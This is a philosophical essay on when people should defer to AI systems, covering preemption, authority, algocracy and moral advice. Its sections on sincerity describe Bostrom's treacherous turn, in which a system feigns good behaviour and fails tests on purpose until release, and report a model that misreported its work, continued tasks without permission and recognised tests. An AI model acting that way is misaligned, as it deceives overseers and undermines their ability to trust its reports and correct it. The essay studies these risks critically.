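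*Testimony* is what people tell one another, and philosophers usually define it as requiring an intention to communicate. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, proposes keeping such definitions and modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers. People can then apply what they know about choosing between human experts without claiming that a program intends to communicate. Like any analogy, this one will fail in places, so each conclusion drawn from it needs checking.

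Calling a system an instrument rather than a testifier does make one practical difference. Someone who treats it as an instrument will check its calibration and range, as she would with a pressure gauge, but she won't ask whether it is honest, because a gauge has no motive to deceive. If it is safer to think of some AI systems as testifiers, that is mainly because people will then ask whether those systems are honest.

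### The track-record argument for preemption

Suppose that a system does qualify. Linda Zagzebski, a leading defender of preemption, drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose own subject was the authority to direct action. Their track-record argument goes roughly like this:

1. In this domain, the source is reliably right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt its verdict, you will be right as often as it is.
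3. If you also weigh your own reasons, you will sometimes reject its verdict, and then you will usually be wrong.
4. You should form your beliefs in whatever way makes them true most often.

So you should let its verdict replace your own reasons.

For example, a driver who leaves a good navigation app's route whenever he has a hunch about the ring road will probably arrive later on average than if he always followed it. His hunches are also partly based on traffic the app has already counted, so adding them to its recommendation would count some of the same evidence twice.

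The third premise is the weak one. It does not follow from the first, because a source can be better than you overall but worse on the occasions when you would overrule it. If the driver can see a fallen tree across the road, he should turn round whatever the app recommends. Preemptionists can allow for this. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, for instance, let a reason defeat an authority's verdict only if it bears on the source's credibility. The tree would count because it shows that the app lacks information, but a general dislike of the ring road would not.

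The preemption account is also incomplete, because people have to identify an authority before they can defer to it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to find an authority and then believing things on its authority. A patient who chooses a surgeon by her results is using his own reasoning, and he needs it again to reconsider that choice if he learns that the results were faked.

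### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange applies the argument to AI and calls the resulting view *AI preemptionism*. He grants that this looks even more attractive than deference to people. Some specialised systems make fewer errors than experts do, and they don't get tired. (He admits in a footnote that language models have their own oddities, such as changing their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options change places.)

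He then argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

His first objection is that authorities miss things. A patient may know something her doctor has overlooked, and if she discards her own reasons, that information is lost. With an AI system, she may assume from its success that it has taken everything into account, and she can't easily check.

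People can also grow up trusting the wrong authorities. Someone in a cult who replaces his own reasons with the leader's has none left that could show him the mistake. Lange thinks that AI systems could trap people more subtly, because they can also shape what people see, and that they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user. This is true of a program that prints only a diagnosis. Language models often express doubt and give reasons, but a user still has to find out whether the doubt appears when the answer is wrong and whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

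Finally, preemption can leave people with a correct belief but no understanding of why it is correct. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis has little basis for deciding what to do if the patient gets worse.

A preemptionist can answer much of this. The cult member was wrong to treat his leader as an authority, so his case doesn't show that people shouldn't defer to real authorities. And someone who defers about what to believe can still remember her own reasons and keep studying the subject. The objection about missing information is harder to answer, because even a genuine authority can lack a fact that the user has.

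Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, he says, the user should withhold or revisit her deference under any of four conditions. A pharmacist with a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations might meet them like this:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. They tested the program on adults, and the patient is a baby.
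- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The pharmacist has twice seen the program confuse two drugs with similar names.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. The hospital's toxicologist thinks the combination is safe.
- **New evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The patient mentions a herbal remedy that isn't in her records.

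If none of these four conditions applies, the user defers. This rule is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since a sensible preemptionist could accept all four as reasons to doubt the source in a particular case. The remaining dispute is whether the user's ordinary opinion should count when none of them applies.

### An example with numbers

In this invented example, you and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The system is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. Your errors and the system's are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong on the questions you get right and the ones you get wrong.

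| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 630 | 270 |
| System is wrong | 70 | 30 |

You and the system agree whenever you are both right or both wrong, which happens 660 times. The shared answer is right in 630 of those cases, or about 95%. You disagree 340 times, and the system is right in 270 of those, or about 79%.

So the system's answer is always the best one to give, as the preemptionist says, but your own view should affect how sure you are of it. A strict preemptionist is 90% sure of every answer. That matches the system's average accuracy but doesn't distinguish the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

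That distinction is useful when you can pay a specialist to check some of the answers. She will catch 70 of the system's 100 errors if you send her only the 340 disagreements, but about 34 if you send her 340 answers picked at random.

Your view matters even more if a second system, also right 90% of the time and with independent errors, gives the opposite answer. The two systems cancel out, so your opinion, which could not outweigh either one alone, makes the answer you favor 70% likely. If you had discarded your own reasons, you would have no basis for choosing between the two answers.

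Lange warns that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to a system may lose the ability to check its answers. The example makes this worry precise. If your accuracy drops to 50%, the system's answer is 90% likely to be right whether or not you agree with it, so your opinion no longer helps anyone find its mistakes.

#### When to overrule a better source

You can average 70% and still be much better on some questions. Suppose you have special knowledge about a tenth of the questions and get 97% of those right, but only 67% of the rest. Your average is still 70%. If the system is right 90% of the time on both kinds, overruling it on the questions you know about raises your combined accuracy from 90% to 90.7%.

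The gain is small, and it depends on recognising those questions. If you overrule the system on a tenth of the questions and have no special knowledge about any of them, accuracy falls to 87.7%. To break even, you must actually have special knowledge in about 77% of the cases where you think you do. The best argument for preemption as a working rule is that confident people often misjudge how good their reasons are, and they lose more by wrongly overruling a better source than they gain by rightly overruling it.

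Lange's condition about new evidence helps here because it is easier to check than a feeling of confidence. The pharmacist can look at the records and see that the herbal remedy is missing, without having to judge whether she is unusually good at this sort of case.

#### When errors are shared

The figures change if you and the system make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, you are wrong on every question the system gets wrong, and on some others. Out of 1,000 questions, you are both right on 700, both wrong on 100, and only the system is right on the other 200. When you agree, the answer is right in 700 of 800 cases, or 87.5%. The system is right in all 200 cases where you disagree.

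Agreement should now make you slightly less confident in the system's answer than its record alone would, and disagreement should make you certain that the system is right and you are wrong. With independent errors, both effects were reversed.

Errors are never shared that perfectly, but some overlap is common. A student and a language model may have picked up the same misconception from the same textbooks, and two models may agree because they learned from much the same material. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Asking the same model again in a new window is not much better. The most useful opinion is one you form before you read the system's answer, because afterwards it is hard to tell whether you agree independently or have been convinced by it.

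#### When the question is a different kind of question

The 90% figure applies only to the kind of question on which someone measured it. Suppose the system is right only 60% of the time on another kind of question, while you are still right 70% of the time. When you disagree, you are right in about 61% of cases, so your own view is the better guide. If you assume the system is still right 90% of the time, you will follow it and be wrong more often than if you had never asked.

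A system's answer may give no sign that the question fell outside the domain in which the system was validated. For example, a program developed for adult chest scans will usually return a result for a child's scan in the same format. That is why Lange refers to the *validated* domain and not to every question the system will accept.

Even inside the domain, a rare condition can change the result. Suppose that only one patient in a hundred has the condition, and that you and the system are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. If you both answer "yes", the chance that the patient is ill is only about 18%, because there are so many healthy patients that shared false alarms outnumber shared correct diagnoses. The 95% is an average over all the cases in which you agree, and most of those are correct answers of "no".

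### Deferring to a superintelligence

As the source improves, your own view matters less. If the system is right 99.9% of the time and you are still right 70% of the time, its answer is about 99.96% likely to be right when you agree and about 99.8% likely when you don't. The total evidence view and preemption then lead to almost the same confidence in the answer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, so he concludes that people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* calls this a heuristic, so it may have exceptions.

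Bostrom discusses the principle when considering how to choose goals for a superintelligence. People may be badly mistaken about what is good for them or what is right, and if they write their present opinions into the system, they may preserve those mistakes. He suggests leaving some of the thinking to the superintelligence, which might not make the same mistakes.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman object to handing over this much judgement, even to a system that judges well. They follow Aristotle, who thought that living well partly consists of exercising practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in particular circumstances. People acquire that ability by using it. A judge who leaves more and more of her sentencing to an algorithm gets less practice, and may become worse at the sentences she still decides herself.

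Some philosophers have proposed a compromise, the *principle of epistemic heed*. People should use their own reason as much as possible while paying close attention to a superintelligence's opinion whenever they can get it. In outline, you would:

1. Work out your own answer.
2. Learn the system's answer, and the reasoning and data behind it.
3. Compare the two and look for the source of any difference.
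4. Decide, leaning towards the system's answer where it is clearly better placed.

An obvious objection is that heeding takes longer and doesn't make the system's answer more accurate, so if the answer was correct, you could have accepted it immediately. Defenders reply that people also walk to places they could reach faster by car, because they want more from the journey than speed. Similarly, someone may care about exercising her judgement as well as getting the right answer.

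This is a good reply for a person choosing a career or deciding how to bring up a child, but not for a paramedic, who should not delay treatment to practise her own judgment. Heeding a system also depends on being able to follow its reasoning. Some of a superintelligence's arguments might be too long or difficult for anyone to work through quickly, so people might have to accept its conclusions long before they could compare its reasons with their own. When a disagreement persists, someone who heeds the system will usually end up with the same answer as someone who defers to it, but she stays in practice and has a chance to notice if something is wrong.

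Bostrom's argument for deference has another gap, because it is about what a superintelligence *believes*, while people would have access only to what it *told* them. If the two differ, the accuracy of its beliefs is no reason to accept its statements.

### Competence and sincerity

*Competence* is the ability to get the right answer, and *sincerity* is the disposition to pass it on. For example, a forger who vouches for a painting is competent but not sincere.

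An AI system may have no beliefs to be sincere about, but we can still ask whether its answer follows the truth when something else, such as what its developers rewarded in training, favours a different answer.

A good record doesn't show that a source is honest if the source had no reason to mislead during the period it covers. An honest source and a calculating one would both have given correct answers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A thousand more correct answers of the same kind will not help much, and a calculating source may even give them to build trust that it can exploit later.

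Juan Pujol, a double agent who worked for Britain in the Second World War, gained the trust of German intelligence partly by sending it true reports. Some had little value, and others arrived just too late to be useful. Three days after the Normandy landings, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks. They could have checked many of his earlier reports and found them accurate.

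#### The treacherous turn

Bostrom raised the same possibility about AI. Suppose developers keep an advanced system in a closed environment, test it many times and release it only if it behaves well. A system with harmful aims might understand this, behave well until its release, and act on its aims only once people can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not show good intentions, because a well-meaning system and a patient, hostile one would both pass.

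Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this with an argument about God. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, which looks like evidence against an all-powerful and perfectly good God. Sceptical theists reply that people can't judge this, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. In both cases, someone appeals to a mind much greater than ours to deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem.

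The comparison matters because sceptical theism may undermine ordinary moral judgements. Someone who finds an injured child in the woods should obviously help. But if she thinks that any suffering may serve a greater good beyond her understanding, it isn't clear why she should be confident that she ought to help. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom, who allows that a system might hide its abilities and deliberately fail some tests. If so, no test could reassure anyone, and a dangerous system might already exist, perhaps even IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

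Danaher thinks the argument can go in two directions from here. Either this degree of suspicion is absurd, and people should drop or revise the idea and continue with cautious testing, or Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence might do, and people should be even more worried than he is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher compares the suspicion to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. He does not think the bare possibility of deception should count for so much without some discussion of how likely it is.

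That last point is fair, but the comparison with Hume goes too far, because the sun has no motive to behave differently when someone is watching. Employers know that candidates behave unusually well in interviews, so they ask for references and set a trial period rather than give up on hiring. How suspicious it is reasonable to be of a source depends on whether it has a motive to mislead, whether it can tell when people are testing it, and whether anyone has caught it misleading them before. Researchers can collect evidence on all three.

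#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Some evidence of this kind appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. At times it did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission.

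Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. So the model had become more competent but less reliable in reporting on its own work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it tells the user about its work.

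A false report can come from a mistake, or from training that rewarded reports of success more than accurate ones, so none of this shows that the model had a hidden plan. This is also not a treacherous turn, since the tests caught it. But whatever the cause, someone who wants to know whether the model finished a job can't rely on its report alone, even if the model is good at that job.

A more capable model can behave better than a weaker one. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a weaker model. Sincerity can increase or decrease as competence grows, so people have to measure each separately.

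OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises tests could behave differently outside them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

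#### How much a slanted source is worth

Suspicion should reduce the value of some answers more than others. In this invented example, a coding model reports whether each of its programs works, and half of them do. On a random 20% of occasions, it reports success regardless. Otherwise it reports honestly and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the program works.

If the program works, the model reports success with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. If the program doesn't work, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, compared with 9 for a model that always reports honestly, so a report of success makes it only about 77% likely that the program works.

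A report of failure loses none of its value as evidence. The model gives one with probability 0.08 if the program works and 0.72 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is still 9 and the report is 90% likely to be true. A user who knows that a model tends to overreport success can therefore readily believe its reports of problems and look for other evidence when it reports success.

### The cost of not deferring

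Refusing to rely on a better source also leads to mistakes. In the example with 1,000 questions, someone who ignores the system gives 700 correct answers instead of 900. She avoids the 70 errors that the system would have led her into, but makes 270 that it would have prevented. If the questions are about cancer, that is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of independence.

A partly insincere source can be better than none. Suppose you are right 70% of the time on your own, and half the true answers are "yes". A system answers "yes" regardless of the truth on a random fifth of the questions, and is right 90% of the time on the rest. It is still right 82% of the time overall. It would have to answer this way on half the questions before its accuracy fell to yours. The mere possibility that a source is slanted is therefore a poor reason to ignore it.

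But this calculation assumes that the slanted answers are spread evenly and that every error is equally bad. A source that wanted to mislead would choose when to do it, as Pujol did. A man who repays nine loans of $10 and vanishes with the tenth, of $10,000, has kept his word 90% of the time. His record is a good guide to whether he would repay another $10, but not to whether he would repay a larger loan.

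The best policy therefore varies by question, even for a single system. If the user can check the answer, or could easily correct a mistake, she loses little by deferring and usually gains. She has more reason to hold back when an error would be irreversible, when she could not detect it, or when the system's training may have favoured a false answer. She might accept a model's figure for the boiling point of ethanol without checking it, but ask for the test log before accepting its claim that its own code works.

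## Whether being right gives a right to decide

Knowing better sometimes seems to give one person a say over what another does. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) imagines a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation but can tell a second passenger how to do it. The second passenger already has a duty to help, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do so. He therefore ought to do what the doctor says, because the doctor says it. If a program on his phone gave better instructions than the doctor, it is hard to see why he shouldn't follow those instead.

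### Raz's argument

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that nobody ever has a duty to obey. He held that people have a duty to always act on their own moral judgement, and that they fail in this duty when they do something merely because an authority commands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the best-known reply, by Joseph Raz. Under his *normal justification thesis*, A has authority over S if S is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to S by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

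Raz adds a limit, often called the *independence condition*. As Bix (2006) summarises it in *Raz, Authority, and Conceptual Analysis*, it must not be especially important that people decide the matter for themselves.

Unlike advice, a binding directive preempts some of a person's other reasons for acting. If a manager tells an employee to restock the shelves, the employee shouldn't refuse on the grounds that sweeping the floor would be more efficient. She may still refuse if the shelves are about to fall on her, because safety isn't something the manager can settle.

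Raz wrote about people, but his argument depends on how well someone would do by following the directives, not on who or what issues them. It is therefore the best argument available for letting a superior system decide.

A system that outperforms doctors would pass both of Raz's tests if it told a woman with tuberculosis to take her tablets for six months, even though she felt well after two. She already has reasons to recover and to avoid infecting her family, but on her own judgement she would stop early. Hardly anyone thinks it important that patients work out for themselves how long the bacteria survive.

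The same system might recommend another round of chemotherapy to a man of 80. It correctly predicts that he would live four months longer and feel ill for most of that time. Whether the extra months are worth it depends partly on what he wants to do with the time he has left. Most people think he should make this decision himself, even if he might make it badly. Here the system fails the independence condition, so it lacks authority even though its predictions are as good as before.

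A program that beats professional investors is better than them only at earning returns. Suppose a man has promised to lend his sister money to save her restaurant. The program recommends against the loan, correctly predicting that it would leave him poorer. But he also has a reason to keep his promise, and the program's investment record doesn't show how much weight that reason should get. He could get richer by following the recommendation and still act less well on his reasons as a whole.

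Even if the man has made no promises and wants only a decent pension, the program's authority over him can still be questioned. Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that helping someone comply better with the reasons he already has is the wrong kind of reason for authority. If the man ignores the program and buys shares in his favourite football club, he is foolish but hasn't disobeyed anyone. A follower of Raz can reply that he still ought to stop second-guessing the program. Darwall and the follower of Raz may then agree about what the man should do and disagree only about whether anyone has the standing to hold him to it. That standing is a large part of what people usually mean by a right to decide.

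To outperform a legislature, a system would need to do more than predict the effects of laws. A legislature also decides how many jobs to give up for a cleaner river, and even a perfect forecast of both would not settle that. Raz's thesis also applies to each person separately. A system might have authority over most people about food safety but not over a microbiologist who knows more about it, whereas a food safety law is meant to bind everyone, including the microbiologist.

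The independence condition is harder to apply here than to the cancer patient, who decides mainly for himself. A voter who helps decide about the river also decides for everyone downstream. Those who think citizens should make such decisions even when a system would decide better need a further argument, such as that people deserve an equal say in rules that others will enforce against them. Scott Hershovitz concludes in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis is an inadequate test of political legitimacy.

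Expertise can still be a good reason to give someone a post that carries authority. Viehoff distinguishes this from the claim that people must obey an expert because she is an expert. The head of a central bank should understand economics, but her decisions on interest rates are binding because she holds the post. If the government had mistakenly appointed a less able rival, the rival's decisions would be binding instead. A parliament could similarly let an AI system set interest rates because it does this well, but the system's authority would come from parliament, which could take the job away.

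### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers whether economists should get extra votes because they know more about economic policy. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He doesn't dispute that some people know better than others, but he argues that this doesn't give them authority without a further principle connecting the two.

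Estlund holds that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but a wide range of others do. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* gives religion as an example. Even if one religion is correct, including in what it implies about politics, its followers can't justify ruling everyone else on that basis, because reasonable people outside it may not accept that it is correct.

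An AI system with a public record might do better than a church on this test, at least when it makes predictions. People of any religion can compare its unemployment forecasts with the official figures. They are much less likely to agree on whether it is right to accept more unemployment in return for lower prices. So relying on a system for forecasts is easier to justify than letting it choose the policy.

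The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best", when true, is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that a majority can boss people around just as experts can. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepted the point about majorities and agreed that some bosses are legitimate, but maintained that knowing best isn't what makes them legitimate.

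Mulligan, who defends *epistocracy* (rule by those with the relevant knowledge), argues that Estlund's objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system of government. If one reasonable objection is enough to rule out government by experts, someone can presumably find a reasonable objection to majority rule too. Estlund's best reply is that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a fellow citizen is a better judge. But this reply only helps if people should have equal votes unless there is a good enough reason against it, which is part of what defenders of epistocracy dispute.

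Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. The people who know best could be a group that knows more about one set of decisions for a short time, rather than a permanent elite. His own modest argument against moving from expertise to authority is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose a town would respect a water ration it had voted for but ignore a better one imposed by a program. The town would then save more water by voting.

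Viehoff opposes epistocracy without relying on Estlund's requirement. If the point of obeying an expert is to make up for your own poor judgement, you must be better at identifying the expert than at judging the matter yourself. Suppose you are right 70% of the time, a real expert is right 90% of the time and a convincing fake is right 40% of the time. If you pick the real expert with probability *p* and then always obey, you will be right with probability

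0.9p + 0.4(1 − p),

which is more than 0.7 only if *p* is more than 0.6.

Patients who disagree about medicine can often still agree on which doctor is the expert, because they can see which one cures more people. But Viehoff points out that governments do more than tell people how to reach goals they already have. A law that makes parents send their children to school applies even to parents who don't want their children educated. Whoever makes such laws has to weigh very different considerations against each other, and people with different moral views will disagree about who the experts at this are. So no single expert will have the authority over most of the population that a government needs.

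This argument depends on people having varied moral views, as Viehoff acknowledges. It also allows for authority on narrower questions. A system with a clearly better record could have the same kind of authority as the doctor on the plane, but only over people who already have reason to pursue the goal it serves.

### Government by algorithm

Public bodies use programs to decide whom to investigate for tax evasion, among other things. In 2016, Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asked what growing reliance on such programs does to the legitimacy of public decisions. By *algocracy* he means a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. This doesn't require any machine to seize power. His argument is short:

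1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A program assigns each product to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. He worries that the same could happen with taxes, policing and courts.

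Danaher thinks that when the state can force people to comply, citizens need more than the rough idea of a program's purpose that the warehouse workers have. They needn't understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. This is difficult because companies and governments keep some programs secret, machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, and many programs depend on one another.

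His first premise is easier to dispute. Most people already live under tax laws they couldn't explain, and rely on experts to understand them. Danaher replies that this is a compromise we should probably improve on if we can. He also accepts that algorithms have advantages. They could catch more tax evaders, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they could treat minorities more fairly by leaving fewer decisions to officials who may be biased. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures, so these benefits count in favour of algorithms even if citizens can't follow how they work. In a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, he argues that algorithmic government can free people as well as enslave them.

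One remedy is to have a person review each decision, but this achieves little if the reviewer can't follow the program. If only a few specialists can follow it, everyone else has to trust them. Danaher also considers giving citizens their own AI assistants, which would leave them relying on another program and on the people who built it. He mentions the human–computer chess teams of the time, in which strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. He doubts that any one remedy would be enough, though several together might be.

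The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that patients have good reasons to trust surgeons without following every decision. People can check whether treatments work, and doctors' interests largely match their patients'. Agencies and companies that exercise power through computers often meet neither condition, so it can be fair to ask more of a tax program than of a surgeon.

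Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, adds that power must be exercised by the right people as well as for the right purposes. If a man buys an accurate speed camera and starts sending fines to drivers on his street, they don't owe him anything, even if he fines only people who were speeding and asks for exactly what the law prescribes.

### Skill and goals

A brilliant burglar is good at choosing tools, timing and escape routes, but that doesn't make burglary a good goal. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any *final goal*, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would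 become very good at chemistry and logistics because both help to make paperclips, but these skills would give it no reason to want anything else.

The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so these models may be much more likely to have decent goals than a system chosen at random. That is a reason to study the effects of the training, since further proof that a model is good at chemistry won't help much in judging its goals.

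Many philosophers think we can also use reason to work out which goals to have. Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds every rational being. Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. Someone might start by defending her own interests with arguments that others could accept, and end up concluding that other people's interests matter just as much as hers. If there are moral truths to discover, a system much better than people at discovering truths might find them and give up a goal such as making paperclips.

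That argument has two steps, from intelligence to moral knowledge and from moral knowledge to better goals. Bostrom could accept the first and still reject the second, since a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Some philosophers would say that the swindler doesn't really know this, because moral knowledge always motivates people at least a little, but a little motivation may not be enough to stop him.

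Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who worry about superintelligence use two ideas of intelligence, because they imagine a system intelligent enough to outthink people at everything but not intelligent enough to question its own goal. One reply is that the system could question its goal and still keep it. If a system whose goal is to make paperclips considered caring less about them, it might notice that this would lead to fewer paperclips and so keep its goal.

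People can decide whether to follow a particular system's moral advice without settling this dispute. Even if intelligence usually brings moral knowledge, they would still want to check that this system has it.

### The missing answer key

Viehoff explains why moral expertise is unusually hard to recognise by contrasting it with shoemaking. You can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them. But when you look back at someone's moral advice and ask whether it was right, you have to use the same moral judgement you would have used without the advice, so you will tend to rate highest whoever agrees with you.

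This problem has a partial solution. If you often disagree with a friend in the moment but come to agree with her after thinking it over, you have some reason to follow her the next time you have to act before you can think. But you are judging her record by your own considered views, so someone with different views may reasonably prefer another adviser.

People can more easily agree on whether an adviser is careful and unbiased. For instance, researchers can swap the names in a dilemma and see whether a model's verdict changes when it shouldn't. But many advisers could pass such tests, including ones that disagree with each other.

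In two studies, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues instead asked people to rate moral advice (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 2025). In one, participants rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by other people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes both studies from an earlier version of the paper.

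The other study used "The Ethicist", the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. Nine hundred people rated advice that either Appiah or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had written on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly.

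Scientific American quotes the earlier version as claiming that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is more accurate because the study measured what people thought of the advice. If most raters share a moral mistake, advice that contains the same mistake will probably get higher ratings. Slaveholders in 1800, for example, would have been unlikely to give the highest ratings to advice to free their slaves.

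Ratings can also depend on how the advice is written. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports a study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to the human ones on almost every measure. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the higher ratings to the model's style. It also says that the human evaluations came from undergraduates and that there were only ten pairs.

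In Falk, *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", because they have learned from far more books and experiences than any person could. That is a good reason to expect the models to know what people have thought about right and wrong. But to show that the models' own judgements are better than people's, he would need a way to score them that doesn't just count how many people agree.

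A person can still benefit from a model's advice without regarding the model as a moral expert. The model might point out that her planned apology sounds like an excuse, and she can reread the apology and see that it does.

### An adviser that recommends new ends

Marta wants to keep her farm in good condition and pass it on to her children. For 20 years, an AI adviser has told her when to sow, which loans to refuse and which fields would flood, and it has always been right. Now it recommends that she stop trying to keep the farm in the family and devote her money and the rest of her life to protecting wild birds.

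She should first ask the adviser why. If the answer is that her children don't want the farm, that is a factual claim relevant to a goal she already has, and she can check it by asking them. If the answer is that she would be happier working with birds, that is another prediction. The adviser's record gives some support to this prediction, but less than it would to one about floods.

But the adviser may say that she is not mistaken about her children or her happiness, and that birds simply matter more than keeping a farm in the family. Its record then gives almost no support to that judgment, because an adviser with terrible values, or none of its own, could have warned her about the floods just as well.

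Even if the adviser is right about the birds, Marta may have the right to decide how to spend her life. That argument is weaker if the adviser objects that her pesticides are poisoning a neighbour's well, because then she isn't deciding only for herself. But she can test the water and consider what she owes her neighbour. Contaminated water and her duty to her neighbour are much better reasons to stop using the pesticides than the adviser's record with harvests.

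Ignoring advice about ends altogether would also be a mistake. People are sometimes right to change what they care about after a conversation. If Marta has often rejected the adviser's views about what matters and later come to share them, she has some reason to take its view of the birds seriously. But an adviser that understands her well enough might be able to talk her into almost anything, and then her later agreement would be poor evidence that it had been right.

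## Whether a system's success vouches for its makers

People who admire an AI system often go on to trust the company that built it. People were trusting those who showed them wonders long before computers, and one of the most carefully developed forms of this inference is about miracles.

In the Book of Exodus, God sends Moses to tell the Israelites that they will leave Egypt, and gives him signs to perform in case they don't believe him. His staff turns into a snake, his hand becomes leprous, and if neither sign convinces them, he can turn river water into blood. The snake is meant to show who sent Moses, even though it has no bearing on whether anyone will leave Egypt.

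### Miracles as credentials

John Locke, in *A Discourse of Miracles*, which he wrote in 1701 or 1702, compared such signs to the credentials of an ambassador. He defined a miracle as an event that a spectator can observe but not comprehend, that seems to him contrary to the course of nature, and that he takes to be divine. Set out in steps, the argument from miracles is roughly this:

1. The event happened.
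2. It exceeds the ordinary powers of nature.
3. Only God could have caused it.
4. God would not give such a sign to someone with a false message.

So the message is true. (The no-miracles argument about science is a different argument despite its name, since it has no messenger.)

Most people have only testimony for the first premise. In *Of Miracles*, David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of having happened, and a witness reports such things correctly 999 times in 1,000, whether or not they happened. If she says the event happened, her report multiplies the odds by 999, but the event is still only about 0.1% likely.

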